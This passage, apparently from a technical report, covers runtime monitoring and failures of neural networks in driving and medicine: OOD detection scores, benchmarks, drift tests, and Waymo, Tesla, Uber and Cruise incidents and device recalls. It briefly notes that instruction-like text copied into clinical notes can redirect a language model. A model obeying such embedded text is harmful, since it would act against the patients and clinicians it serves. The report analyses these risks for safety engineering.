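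The Thai system still had value with its quality check. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a test with 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system detected 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images. It also led to the referral of 31.5% of patients, whether for disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight.

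When a pedestrian-braking system refuses an input, it cannot refer the case elsewhere, as a clinic can. Refusing a single frame loses a tenth of a second, which is usually tolerable. But mud or low sun spoils many frames in a row, and at 70 km/h the car covers 19 metres during a one-second run of refusals. The overall share of frames refused does not show how common such runs are. If the software refused 20% of frames independently at random, the chance of losing ten in a row would be about one in ten million, much lower than when refusals cluster. Developers should therefore also report how long the runs last and in what conditions.

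### Free text has no schema

These rules are of little use for some inputs. A language model, a network trained to predict and produce text, may receive a single string of characters of almost any length and content. Software can check that the string is not empty, is not too long and has readable characters. A schema would also need to define what each part of the input means, but free text has no fixed parts.

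Suppose a hospital uses a language model to turn doctors' notes into medication orders. If doctors entered the dose in a form, a rule could refuse any amount of morphine above a safe limit. In a note, "50 mg" might be the dose to give now, the total for the past week or an amount the doctor warns against. A program has to interpret the sentence to know which rule applies, and that is the job the hospital gave the model. Notes may also include copied text that reads like an instruction, and no format rule can separate the instructions a model should follow from the text it should only read.

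The hospital could keep the form for the most dangerous values, or have the model fill in the dose box and then check the number against a limit. If the limit were 10 mg, the check would stop a dose of 50 mg but not a dose of 8 mg when the doctor had written 3. Rules about length or readable characters guarantee even less, and would have let through the random letters that Zhou and colleagues gave their robots as an instruction.

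Camera frames have a much stricter format than text, but a valid frame can still be unfamiliar to the network. A sharp daylight photograph of a person in a reflective cape on a snow-covered road has the right number of pixels, a fresh timestamp and good contrast, and the radar may confirm the distance. It passes all five layers even if the training data contained nothing like it. Engineers can write rules only for properties they can name in advance. They can't define similarity to the training images as limits on pixel values, so a detector for unfamiliar images has to learn that similarity from data.

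## Can a system detect inputs its network cannot handle?

A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks during operation whether the system can trust its network's input or output. Some monitors apply fixed rules, like the input checks in the last section. Others learn from data what normal operation looks like, so they can flag an image that no rule covers. Learned monitors also make mistakes, and when dangerous inputs are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones.

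### From a score to an alarm

A learned monitor gives each input a score, which is higher for less familiar inputs. Before deployment, engineers score many familiar images, usually ones they kept out of training, and set a threshold above most of their scores (say 95%). In operation, any score above the threshold raises an alarm.

The simplest scores use the network's own output. A classifier produces a number called a logit for each of its *K* classes, *z*₁ to *z*_K. The softmax formula converts these into probabilities that add up to 1:

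*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / (e^(*z*₁) + … + e^(*z*_K))

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these values, and a monitor can use 1 − max *p*ₖ as its score. The energy score uses only the sum:

*E* = −ln(e^(*z*₁) + … + e^(*z*_K))

Suppose a network with the classes person, vehicle and background produces logits of 8, 2 and 0 for an ordinary pedestrian and 3, −3 and −5 for a strange object. The largest probability is 99.7% in both cases, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same for both inputs. The energy is −8.0 for the pedestrian and −3.0 for the object, so a threshold of −5 would separate them.

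Other monitors measure how far an input is from the training data in feature space, meaning the values in the network's last layer before the logits. A common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

*D* = min over *c* of (*h* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*_c)

Here *h* is the list of feature values, *μ*_c is their average over the training images of class *c*, and the matrix Σ describes how the features vary within classes. With a single feature, *D* is the square of the number of standard deviations between *h* and the nearest class average.

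The simplified person detector described earlier classified a roadside sculpture with an *h* of 5 as a person, with 99.995% confidence. If *h* averages 2 for people and −2 for background, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each, the sculpture is six standard deviations from the nearest average, so *D* is 36. On a bell curve, 95% of familiar images have a *D* below 3.8. With that threshold, the monitor flags the sculpture. It also flags the person lying in the road, whose *h* of −3 is two standard deviations from the background average, because the resulting *D* of 4 is slightly above the threshold. A threshold that accepts 99% of familiar images would be 6.6, and the monitor would miss the person.

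An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Training pushes them towards the same answers on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement can serve as a score for how unfamiliar an image is. One such score is the entropy (uncertainty) of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two networks both give a 50% chance that an image shows a person, the score is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, which suggests the image is ambiguous. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

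Running five networks takes five times as much computation as running one, and their disagreement can become a weaker signal as the training data grows. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that more training data makes the plausible models agree more, even on inputs unlike that data. They tested a related method on a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, and it became worse at detecting inputs outside those classes as the training set grew.

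### Three questions for a monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three questions a monitor can answer. In the pedestrian brake, they would be:

- Is the car outside its operational design domain? SMIRK is outside its domain at night, whatever the camera shows.
- Is the input unfamiliar? A person in a reflective cape on a clear day is within the domain but may be unlike anything in the training data.
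- Is the output wrong? The network may miss an ordinary pedestrian or correctly detect the one in the cape.

A monitor that uses the network's logits or features mixes the last two questions, because its alarm may mean either that the input is unusual or that the network has misread a normal one. Dario and colleagues therefore classify such monitors under the third question, although researchers usually present them as detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

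The first question is easy to answer for time and place, which a clock and a satellite receiver can establish. But the National Academies note that detecting fog or rain may require computer vision, which makes errors of its own. To train such a detector, engineers need examples of all the ways a system could leave its domain.

### How well do monitors detect unfamiliar images?

Here, AUROC is the chance that the monitor scores a random unfamiliar input higher than a random familiar one. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection (FPR@95) is the share of familiar inputs the monitor flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of unfamiliar ones. Some papers instead report the share of unfamiliar inputs the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

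*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shared benchmark and tested nearly 40 detection methods on it. In the largest test, a network trained on ImageNet receives ordinary ImageNet photographs mixed with pictures of things outside its 1,000 categories. These unfamiliar pictures are divided into "near" sets, which are hard to tell from the familiar photographs, and "far" sets, which are easier. No method did best on every dataset. All of them had difficulty when the familiar images included altered ones, such as a blurred dog, which a good classifier should still recognise as a dog.

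Recent results on this benchmark show high false-alarm rates for simple scores. For a ResNet-50 on the far sets, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0.852 and a false-alarm rate of 51%. The energy score does better, with an AUROC of 0.895 and a false-alarm rate of 38%. For networks trained on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-100, *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0.785 and a false-alarm rate of 59% on one near set.

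Larger networks and newer scores do much better, but the results depend heavily on what is unfamiliar. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on the EVA02-L network. The table uses the reversed measure, the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the monitor accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 1.2% |
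| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 5.8% |
| NINCO (hand-checked objects) | 16.9% |
| Textures (surface patterns) | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard (categories from a larger ImageNet) | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k (mislabelled ImageNet photographs) | 65.0% |

The last set is 655 photographs from ImageNet's own validation data that belong in none of its categories. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, that was originally labelled an electric ray. These pictures are unusually difficult because people had once accepted them as examples of familiar categories. The table still overstates how well the monitors would work in practice, because each figure comes from the detector that did best on that set. An engineer who doesn't know what the system will encounter can't choose a detector this way.

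### Three correct alarms and 1,800 false ones

A monitor with excellent benchmark figures can still be impractical if unfamiliar inputs are rare. At ten frames a second, the pedestrian brake processes 36,000 frames an hour. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar frames with a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average it gives

- 36,000 × 0.0001 × 0.95 = 3.4 correct alarms an hour
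- 36,000 × 0.9999 × 0.05 = 1,800 false alarms an hour

Only about one alarm in 500 is correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to flag at most about one in 10,500 familiar frames. At the energy score's 38% false-alarm rate on ResNet-50, the monitor would raise nearly 14,000 false alarms an hour.

Waiting for several alarms in a row can reduce false alarms. If false alarms occur independently, the probability of three in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, which leaves fewer than five an hour. If detections are also independent, an unfamiliar object that stays in view for just three frames would still trigger the alarm 86% of the time (0.95³). The rule adds two frame intervals of delay, during which a car at 70 km/h travels 3.9 metres.

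But false alarms can cluster, just as refused frames do. Suppose every false alarm comes from something harmless, such as an odd shadow, that stays in view for two seconds. The 1,800 false alarms then form 90 runs of 20 frames, and the three-frame rule removes none of them. Waiting for each shadow to pass would let the car travel another 39 metres, half the distance at which SMIRK starts braking for a person standing still. Filtering also can't flag an object that the monitor classifies as familiar in every frame. It works best against brief disturbances, such as electrical noise in a single frame.

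### Monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested all three types of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, added a false box or drew a box whose intersection over union with the true box was below 0.7, a strict threshold.

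The first monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with the limits for the permitted approach, such as a maximum roll of 10 degrees. The second measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The third recorded the range of values that correct detections produced in the network's last internal layer, and rejected detections whose values fell outside that range.

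The first three columns of figures in the table are shares of all test images. The last column, which can be calculated from the others, is the share of errors among the images the monitors accepted.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operational domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
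| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Wrong output | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, and the three types mostly caught different ones. But they rejected 41% of all images to do so. Rejecting the same number at random would have left errors in 12.0% of all images, only slightly more than the 10.5% the monitors left. Dario and colleagues conclude that such systems are not available often enough for safety-critical use.

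The researchers also added blur, fog, noise and extra brightness to the test images. With medium noise, the network was wrong on 60% of images, and the second monitor rejected every image. In the thickest fog, the network was correct on 71% of images, but the same monitor rejected 94% of those correct images. With one kind of blur at medium strength, however, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. The third monitor did badly on noise. At the highest level, the network was wrong on 81.6% of all images, and the monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of all images.

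This monitor for unfamiliar images was deliberately simple, and a better one might reject fewer harmless images. Rejecting most foggy images may also be acceptable if fog is rare and the aircraft has another way to land. Still, the fog result illustrates a general objection to these monitors, that networks often handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones.

### Predicting missed people

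One reply to this objection is to train a monitor on the network's actual mistakes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) did this in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* for YOLOv8, a newer relative of SMIRK's network. They ran YOLOv8 on 64,115 photographs containing people, labelled a photograph unsafe if the network missed at least one person, and trained the monitor to predict this label.

The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from images without labels. It converts each set of features into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. Training makes the angle small for safe photographs and large for unsafe ones. Zimmermann and colleagues chose a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate and tested the monitor on 2,693 other photographs.

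YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the test photographs without a monitor, and 84.5% of those in the photographs that the new monitor accepted. Three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs raised the figure only to 65.1–65.5%. They separated safe from unsafe photographs barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.525 to 0.543, compared with 0.929 for the new monitor. Most of the misses in this test therefore occurred in photographs that the standard detectors did not flag as unusual.

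The improvement to 84.5% comes from rejecting photographs, which removes the people in them from the calculation. YOLOv8 itself doesn't find any more people. Crowded photographs are also more likely to be unsafe under the researchers' definition. A network that finds each person with a probability of 90%, independently, finds everyone in a group of ten only 35% of the time. Some of the gain may therefore come from rejecting crowded photographs, which would be less useful for a car approaching a single pedestrian.

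The gain was much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, the average share of people found rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. In bad weather alone, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. On sketches, one of the standard detectors did better than the new monitor, with 34.1% against 29.5%. Monitors for unfamiliar inputs and monitors trained on past mistakes have different weaknesses, which is a reason to use both. However, the new monitor requires running a second large network, so Zimmermann and colleagues suggest saving time by checking only some frames of a video.

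### When a novelty looks familiar

Networks learn only the features their task requires, so a monitor that relies on those features can miss an unfamiliar kind of input. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features that separate cats from vehicles are much the same for dogs, so a distance-based monitor detected the dogs barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537. Similarly, a pedestrian detector that relies only on upright shapes could fail to distinguish a person lying down from a kerb.

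Broader training can give a network features that a narrow task would not require. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested DINOv3 networks of three sizes and found that the larger ones made unfamiliar images easier to detect. Li and colleagues agree that scale helps but found that it doesn't solve the problem. They trained a simple classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using examples of both, which a real monitor would not have. Even with features from a very large network, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set.

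A monitor can also fail despite having the right features if it can't identify which ones matter. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested networks that match images to written labels. They used a language model to name 20 similar things for each ImageNet category, and the monitor rejected images that matched those names better than the familiar names. The best network accepted 51.3% of the mislabelled photographs. When given the photographs' correct names instead, it accepted 6.0%. The network's features could distinguish most of the photographs, but the monitor needed a list of what it would encounter.

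Training on examples of unfamiliar things has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "other", that contained cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but did badly on hamsters and mice. In another test, they trained a network to be uncertain on a large set of unfamiliar images. The network got better at detecting most new categories, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar categories fell by more than 10%.

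### Can anyone verify a monitor in advance?

Engineers can estimate a monitor's error rate by leaving some kinds of unfamiliar object out of its training and then testing it on them. The National Academies recommend this but warn that the estimate is valid only if the test objects represent what the system will encounter later, and nobody can check that before deployment.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how misleading a weaker test can be. They fitted detectors using examples of unfamiliar images. The usual test used new images from the same unfamiliar dataset, while a stricter one used a dataset the detector had never seen. One detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets, so its AUROC on ImageNet fell from 0.989 in the usual test to 0.917 in the stricter one. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a simple score that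 needs no unfamiliar examples.

Not all tuning has this effect. When Lee and Kang used a separate validation dataset to choose a single constant, the result held up on other datasets. To apply the stricter test to the pedestrian brake, developers could leave out every image of one group, such as wheelchair users, and then measure how many of those images the monitor flags. Repeating this with other groups would show how much the detection rate varies, but not what it would be for something nobody thought to include.

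### Detecting drift over many inputs

A drift test applies the batch comparisons from the last section to a window of recent inputs during operation. If a camera slowly loses brightness, each frame may look normal while the average drifts away from the training data. A drift test doesn't need labels, so it can run before anyone knows whether the model's answers were correct.

SafeML is a family of drift tests for classifiers. As *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes, the software collects operational inputs in a buffer and compares them with trusted training data. For a feature such as brightness, it calculates the empirical cumulative distribution *F*(*x*), the share of values no greater than *x*, for both sets. One common distance between them, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap:

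*d* = max over *x* of |*F*_training(*x*) − *F*_buffer(*x*)|

If 30% of training images but 55% of recent ones have a brightness of at most 0.3, *d* is at least 0.25. The software then repeatedly draws random samples from the data, a method called bootstrapping, to estimate how often chance alone would produce such a distance. It also compares the distance with one or more thresholds, and the system accepts the classifier's output if the distance is below the lowest one. A large distance can prompt a person to intervene. *Q-SafeML* (2025) notes that choosing the thresholds remains difficult.

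The size of the buffer determines what the test can detect. With 100 independent images and a much larger training set, chance produces a *d* above 0.136 about 5% of the time. With 1,000 images, that limit falls to 0.043. At ten frames a second, 1,000 frames take 100 seconds to collect, and they contain much less information than 1,000 independent images because neighbouring frames are so similar. A strange object in view for two seconds appears in only 20 of those frames, so it can change *d* by at most about 0.02. A drift test can therefore reveal that a camera is fading, but it can't protect a pedestrian who is in view for only a few seconds.

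Drift tests are better suited to hospitals, where a model's accuracy is slow to measure because the true outcome may take weeks to arrive. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* tested monitoring that doesn't need these outcomes, using data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor detected changes linked to patient demographics, type of hospital, source of admission and important laboratory tests. Retraining the model when the monitor detected drift significantly improved its performance during the Covid-19 pandemic, although retraining has the risks described earlier.

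*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that a model's performance alone was a poor indicator of whether its input data had changed. It tested three drift detectors on changes that included the arrival of Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The detectors' success depended heavily on the number of images, so a small clinic might wait much longer than a large hospital for the same warning.

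## What do recalls and accident investigations show?

Recalls and official investigations record what went wrong in cars and medical devices already in use. They often reveal failures in how the parts of a system work together, which a test of the neural network alone would miss. Their main weakness is that manufacturers publish very different amounts of detail, and some give no cause.

### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

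In June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, decided to recall all 3,871 of its vehicles that could use freeways without a driver, because they might enter a construction zone and drive through it at speed. Waymo described the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

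Six times in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction area.

For the May events, Waymo wrote that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise the zone would be a functional insufficiency in perception, probably in a learned component. Wrong priorities would be a fault in the decision software, which could occur even if the car detected every cone. Waymo left the form's "description of the cause" blank, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed or whether the training data lacked similar closures.

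Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding back traffic. California barred the company's cars from its freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state's motor vehicle department concluded that the cars kept entering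 construction zones despite earlier corrective action.

Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and issued a new recall of 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn events, but at the end of November it still had no final fix.

The counts alone don't show whether the June update helped. Waymo's form lists 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and Rivers reports 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. The failure rate per closure fell sharply if the cars passed ten times as many closures in the autumn, but rose if they passed half as many.

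### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

Waymo gave a much fuller explanation when its cars passed stopped school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars were stopping or had stopped as required, but some set off again too early. The chain of events was as follows:

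1. The software already had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.
3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that the waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car moved to get out of the way, while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

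This was a systematic failure, because a design change made an existing function go wrong in a particular situation. It resembles the pipeline faults described earlier, in which a model stays the same but its input changes. It's unclear from the form whether the prediction method was learned from data, so the case may not be a failure of a learned component.

Waymo found the first known event, on 22 September, by monitoring its fleet. It installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions related to the fault. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, according to an email from NHTSA to the company (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

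The explanation may have been correct but incomplete. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. But most incidents would fall in that later period even if the weekly rate had dropped by two-thirds, since the first known event came only eight weeks before that date and the inquiry opened more than 50 weeks after it. Still, the further incidents suggest that a car could end up passing a school bus in more than one way, or that the correction did not fully work.

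Two other recalls also involve what a car did after detecting something correctly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 Waymo vehicles that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water possibly too deep to cross, slowed and carried on. A better water detector might not have prevented this, since the system had already detected the danger. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from roads with a high risk of flooding.

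The other recall concerns police officers directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. A car can rely on its memory of a hidden stop sign because the sign will not change, but an officer might give a new signal while hidden, so neither remembering the old signal nor ignoring it is always safe.

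### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The Tesla investigation concerns a question from the last section, whether a system can detect that its input has become unreliable. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise. In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar from the system and relying on cameras alone. It also introduced a runtime monitor, called the degradation detection system, to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough and warn the driver.

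NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it moved the investigation to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis (EA26002). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured.

In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or gave no alert until just before the crash. NHTSA found more such crashes in Tesla's answers, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA later wrote that drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that they needed to step in.

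The causal chain began when glare or dust degraded the camera image, which is a functional insufficiency if the camera itself was working. The monitor then failed to report the problem in time, and the driver did not take over. At 100 km/h, a warning half a second before impact leaves a driver 14 metres to react and brake.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023 to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. In its closing summary of the first stage, NHTSA also mentions a "direct photon-counting" method that, according to Tesla, removes the effect of glare.

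Little is public about how the monitor works. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how soon it alerts the driver and which conditions it cannot recognise. NHTSA also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests radar had helped in some situations, but it is not evidence that radar would have prevented these crashes. An engineering analysis is also not a finding that the cars have a defect.

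### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

The most detailed public account of such a crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. It covers a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night.

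The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not correctly predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed braking for one second, a delay intended to prevent emergency stops for false alarms.

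Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The unstable classification was a functional insufficiency of the perception software, but discarding the position history and delaying the braking were ordinary design decisions. If the tracker had kept the woman's earlier positions, the changing labels might not have mattered.

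In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. It told NHTSA that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and therefore made the car pull over instead of staying where it was. This fallback suited many minor collisions, but not one with a person under the car. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million because the company's first crash reports left out the dragging, which might have stayed out of the records without the video.

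### Recalls of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI-enabled medical devices through a process called 510(k), which does not require manufacturers to run a new trial on patients. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall database. They found that 60 devices (6.3%) had been subject to a total of 182 recalls. They counted a recall once for each device it covered. The main causes, as the manufacturers gave them, were these:

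| Cause | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

A neural network's wrong output, a faulty sensor or a mistake in handwritten code can cause a diagnostic error. Lee and colleagues did not separate these causes, so the 109 recalls are not a count of failures in learned components.

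About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation, meaning that the FDA's public summary reported no test on existing or newly collected patient data. This estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.7 and is adjusted for company type, clearance date and medical specialty.

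*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which 43 (4.8%) had been recalled. The table shows recall rates by whether the manufacturer had run a clinical performance study. The last column is a statistical model's estimate of the chance that a typical radiology device combining software and hardware is recalled within a year.

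| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated one-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% |

Devices without a study had three times the raw recall rate of devices with one, but their risk was only about a third higher in the model's estimates. The difference shrank partly because the model accounts for other differences between the devices, and partly because its method pulls weak effects towards zero. For devices with no information, the estimated recall risk was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. Ren and colleagues still count this as evidence of a higher risk, because their threshold was an 80% probability that the effect was real.

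The two studies have similar findings, but they are not independent, since both start from the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. Neither shows that running a clinical study prevents recalls, because recalls are also associated with other factors. Publicly traded companies, for example, made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but accounted for 92% of recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. Another possible reason is that these companies' devices are more widely sold, so more users can notice and report faults.

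Ren and colleagues found that products combining software with a physical device had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software sold on its own. Many recalls of "AI devices" may therefore have little to do with AI. The problem reports for recalled devices include electrical faults, contamination and packaging, none of which a neural network causes. Eleven recalled devices had reports of software problems, but that category covers both conventional programs and AI. The most common category, with 12 recalled devices, was problems with how people used the product, such as in ways the manufacturer did not expect.

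### Crashes per mile

A list of failures is misleading without a count of the trips on which nothing went wrong. Waymo calculated that over 271 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, a difference of 841 crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and an expected 1,026 for human drivers, or 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles.

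Waymo made this calculation itself, and the human figure is an estimate of how people would have driven the same distance. In *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Loupia (2026) calls the results promising but cautions that they depend on the method. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, gives them some support. It examined about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The two studies' results may differ because Waymo's headline figure covers only crashes that caused injuries.

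Waymo's crash reduction varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the institute's figures as 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and only 35% fewer in San Francisco. CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the overall result. The fleet-wide average therefore depends on where the cars drive.

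This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the places studied. It covers the whole system, including sensors, maps, remote staff and limits on where the cars may drive, so it does not measure how often the neural networks are wrong. A low crash rate is also compatible with a serious hazard in a rare situation. The 11 closed-lane events in autumn 2026 each put construction workers at risk, but they caused no collisions and so had no effect on any crash rate.

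### What incident records leave out

Tesla's nine crashes cannot be turned into a rate because the number of miles FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust is not public. The rate would be 0.09 crashes per million miles if FSD had driven 100 million miles in those conditions, and 3 per million if it had driven 3 million. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not show how many of the miles were in poor visibility.

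The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. A company that records its fleet more thoroughly may find more incidents and look less safe. Waymo owns its cars and can review events that no one complained about, while a carmaker whose customers own the cars may know much less about what happens on the road.

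Near misses are even harder to count. NHTSA's letter to Tesla defines a crash as physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. If FSD fails to detect a stopped car in fog and the driver brakes in time, the event falls outside that definition, even though the system failed in the same way as in a fatal crash. A pedestrian braking system can also fail to detect hundreds of people without drivers noticing, because the drivers avoid them anyway.

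A crash can also occur without any clear failure of the AI component. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The SUV may have hidden the child from the car's cameras until shortly before the impact. Whether the car should have been driving more slowly near a school at drop-off time depends on its speed and sight lines, which a simple crash count doesn't include.

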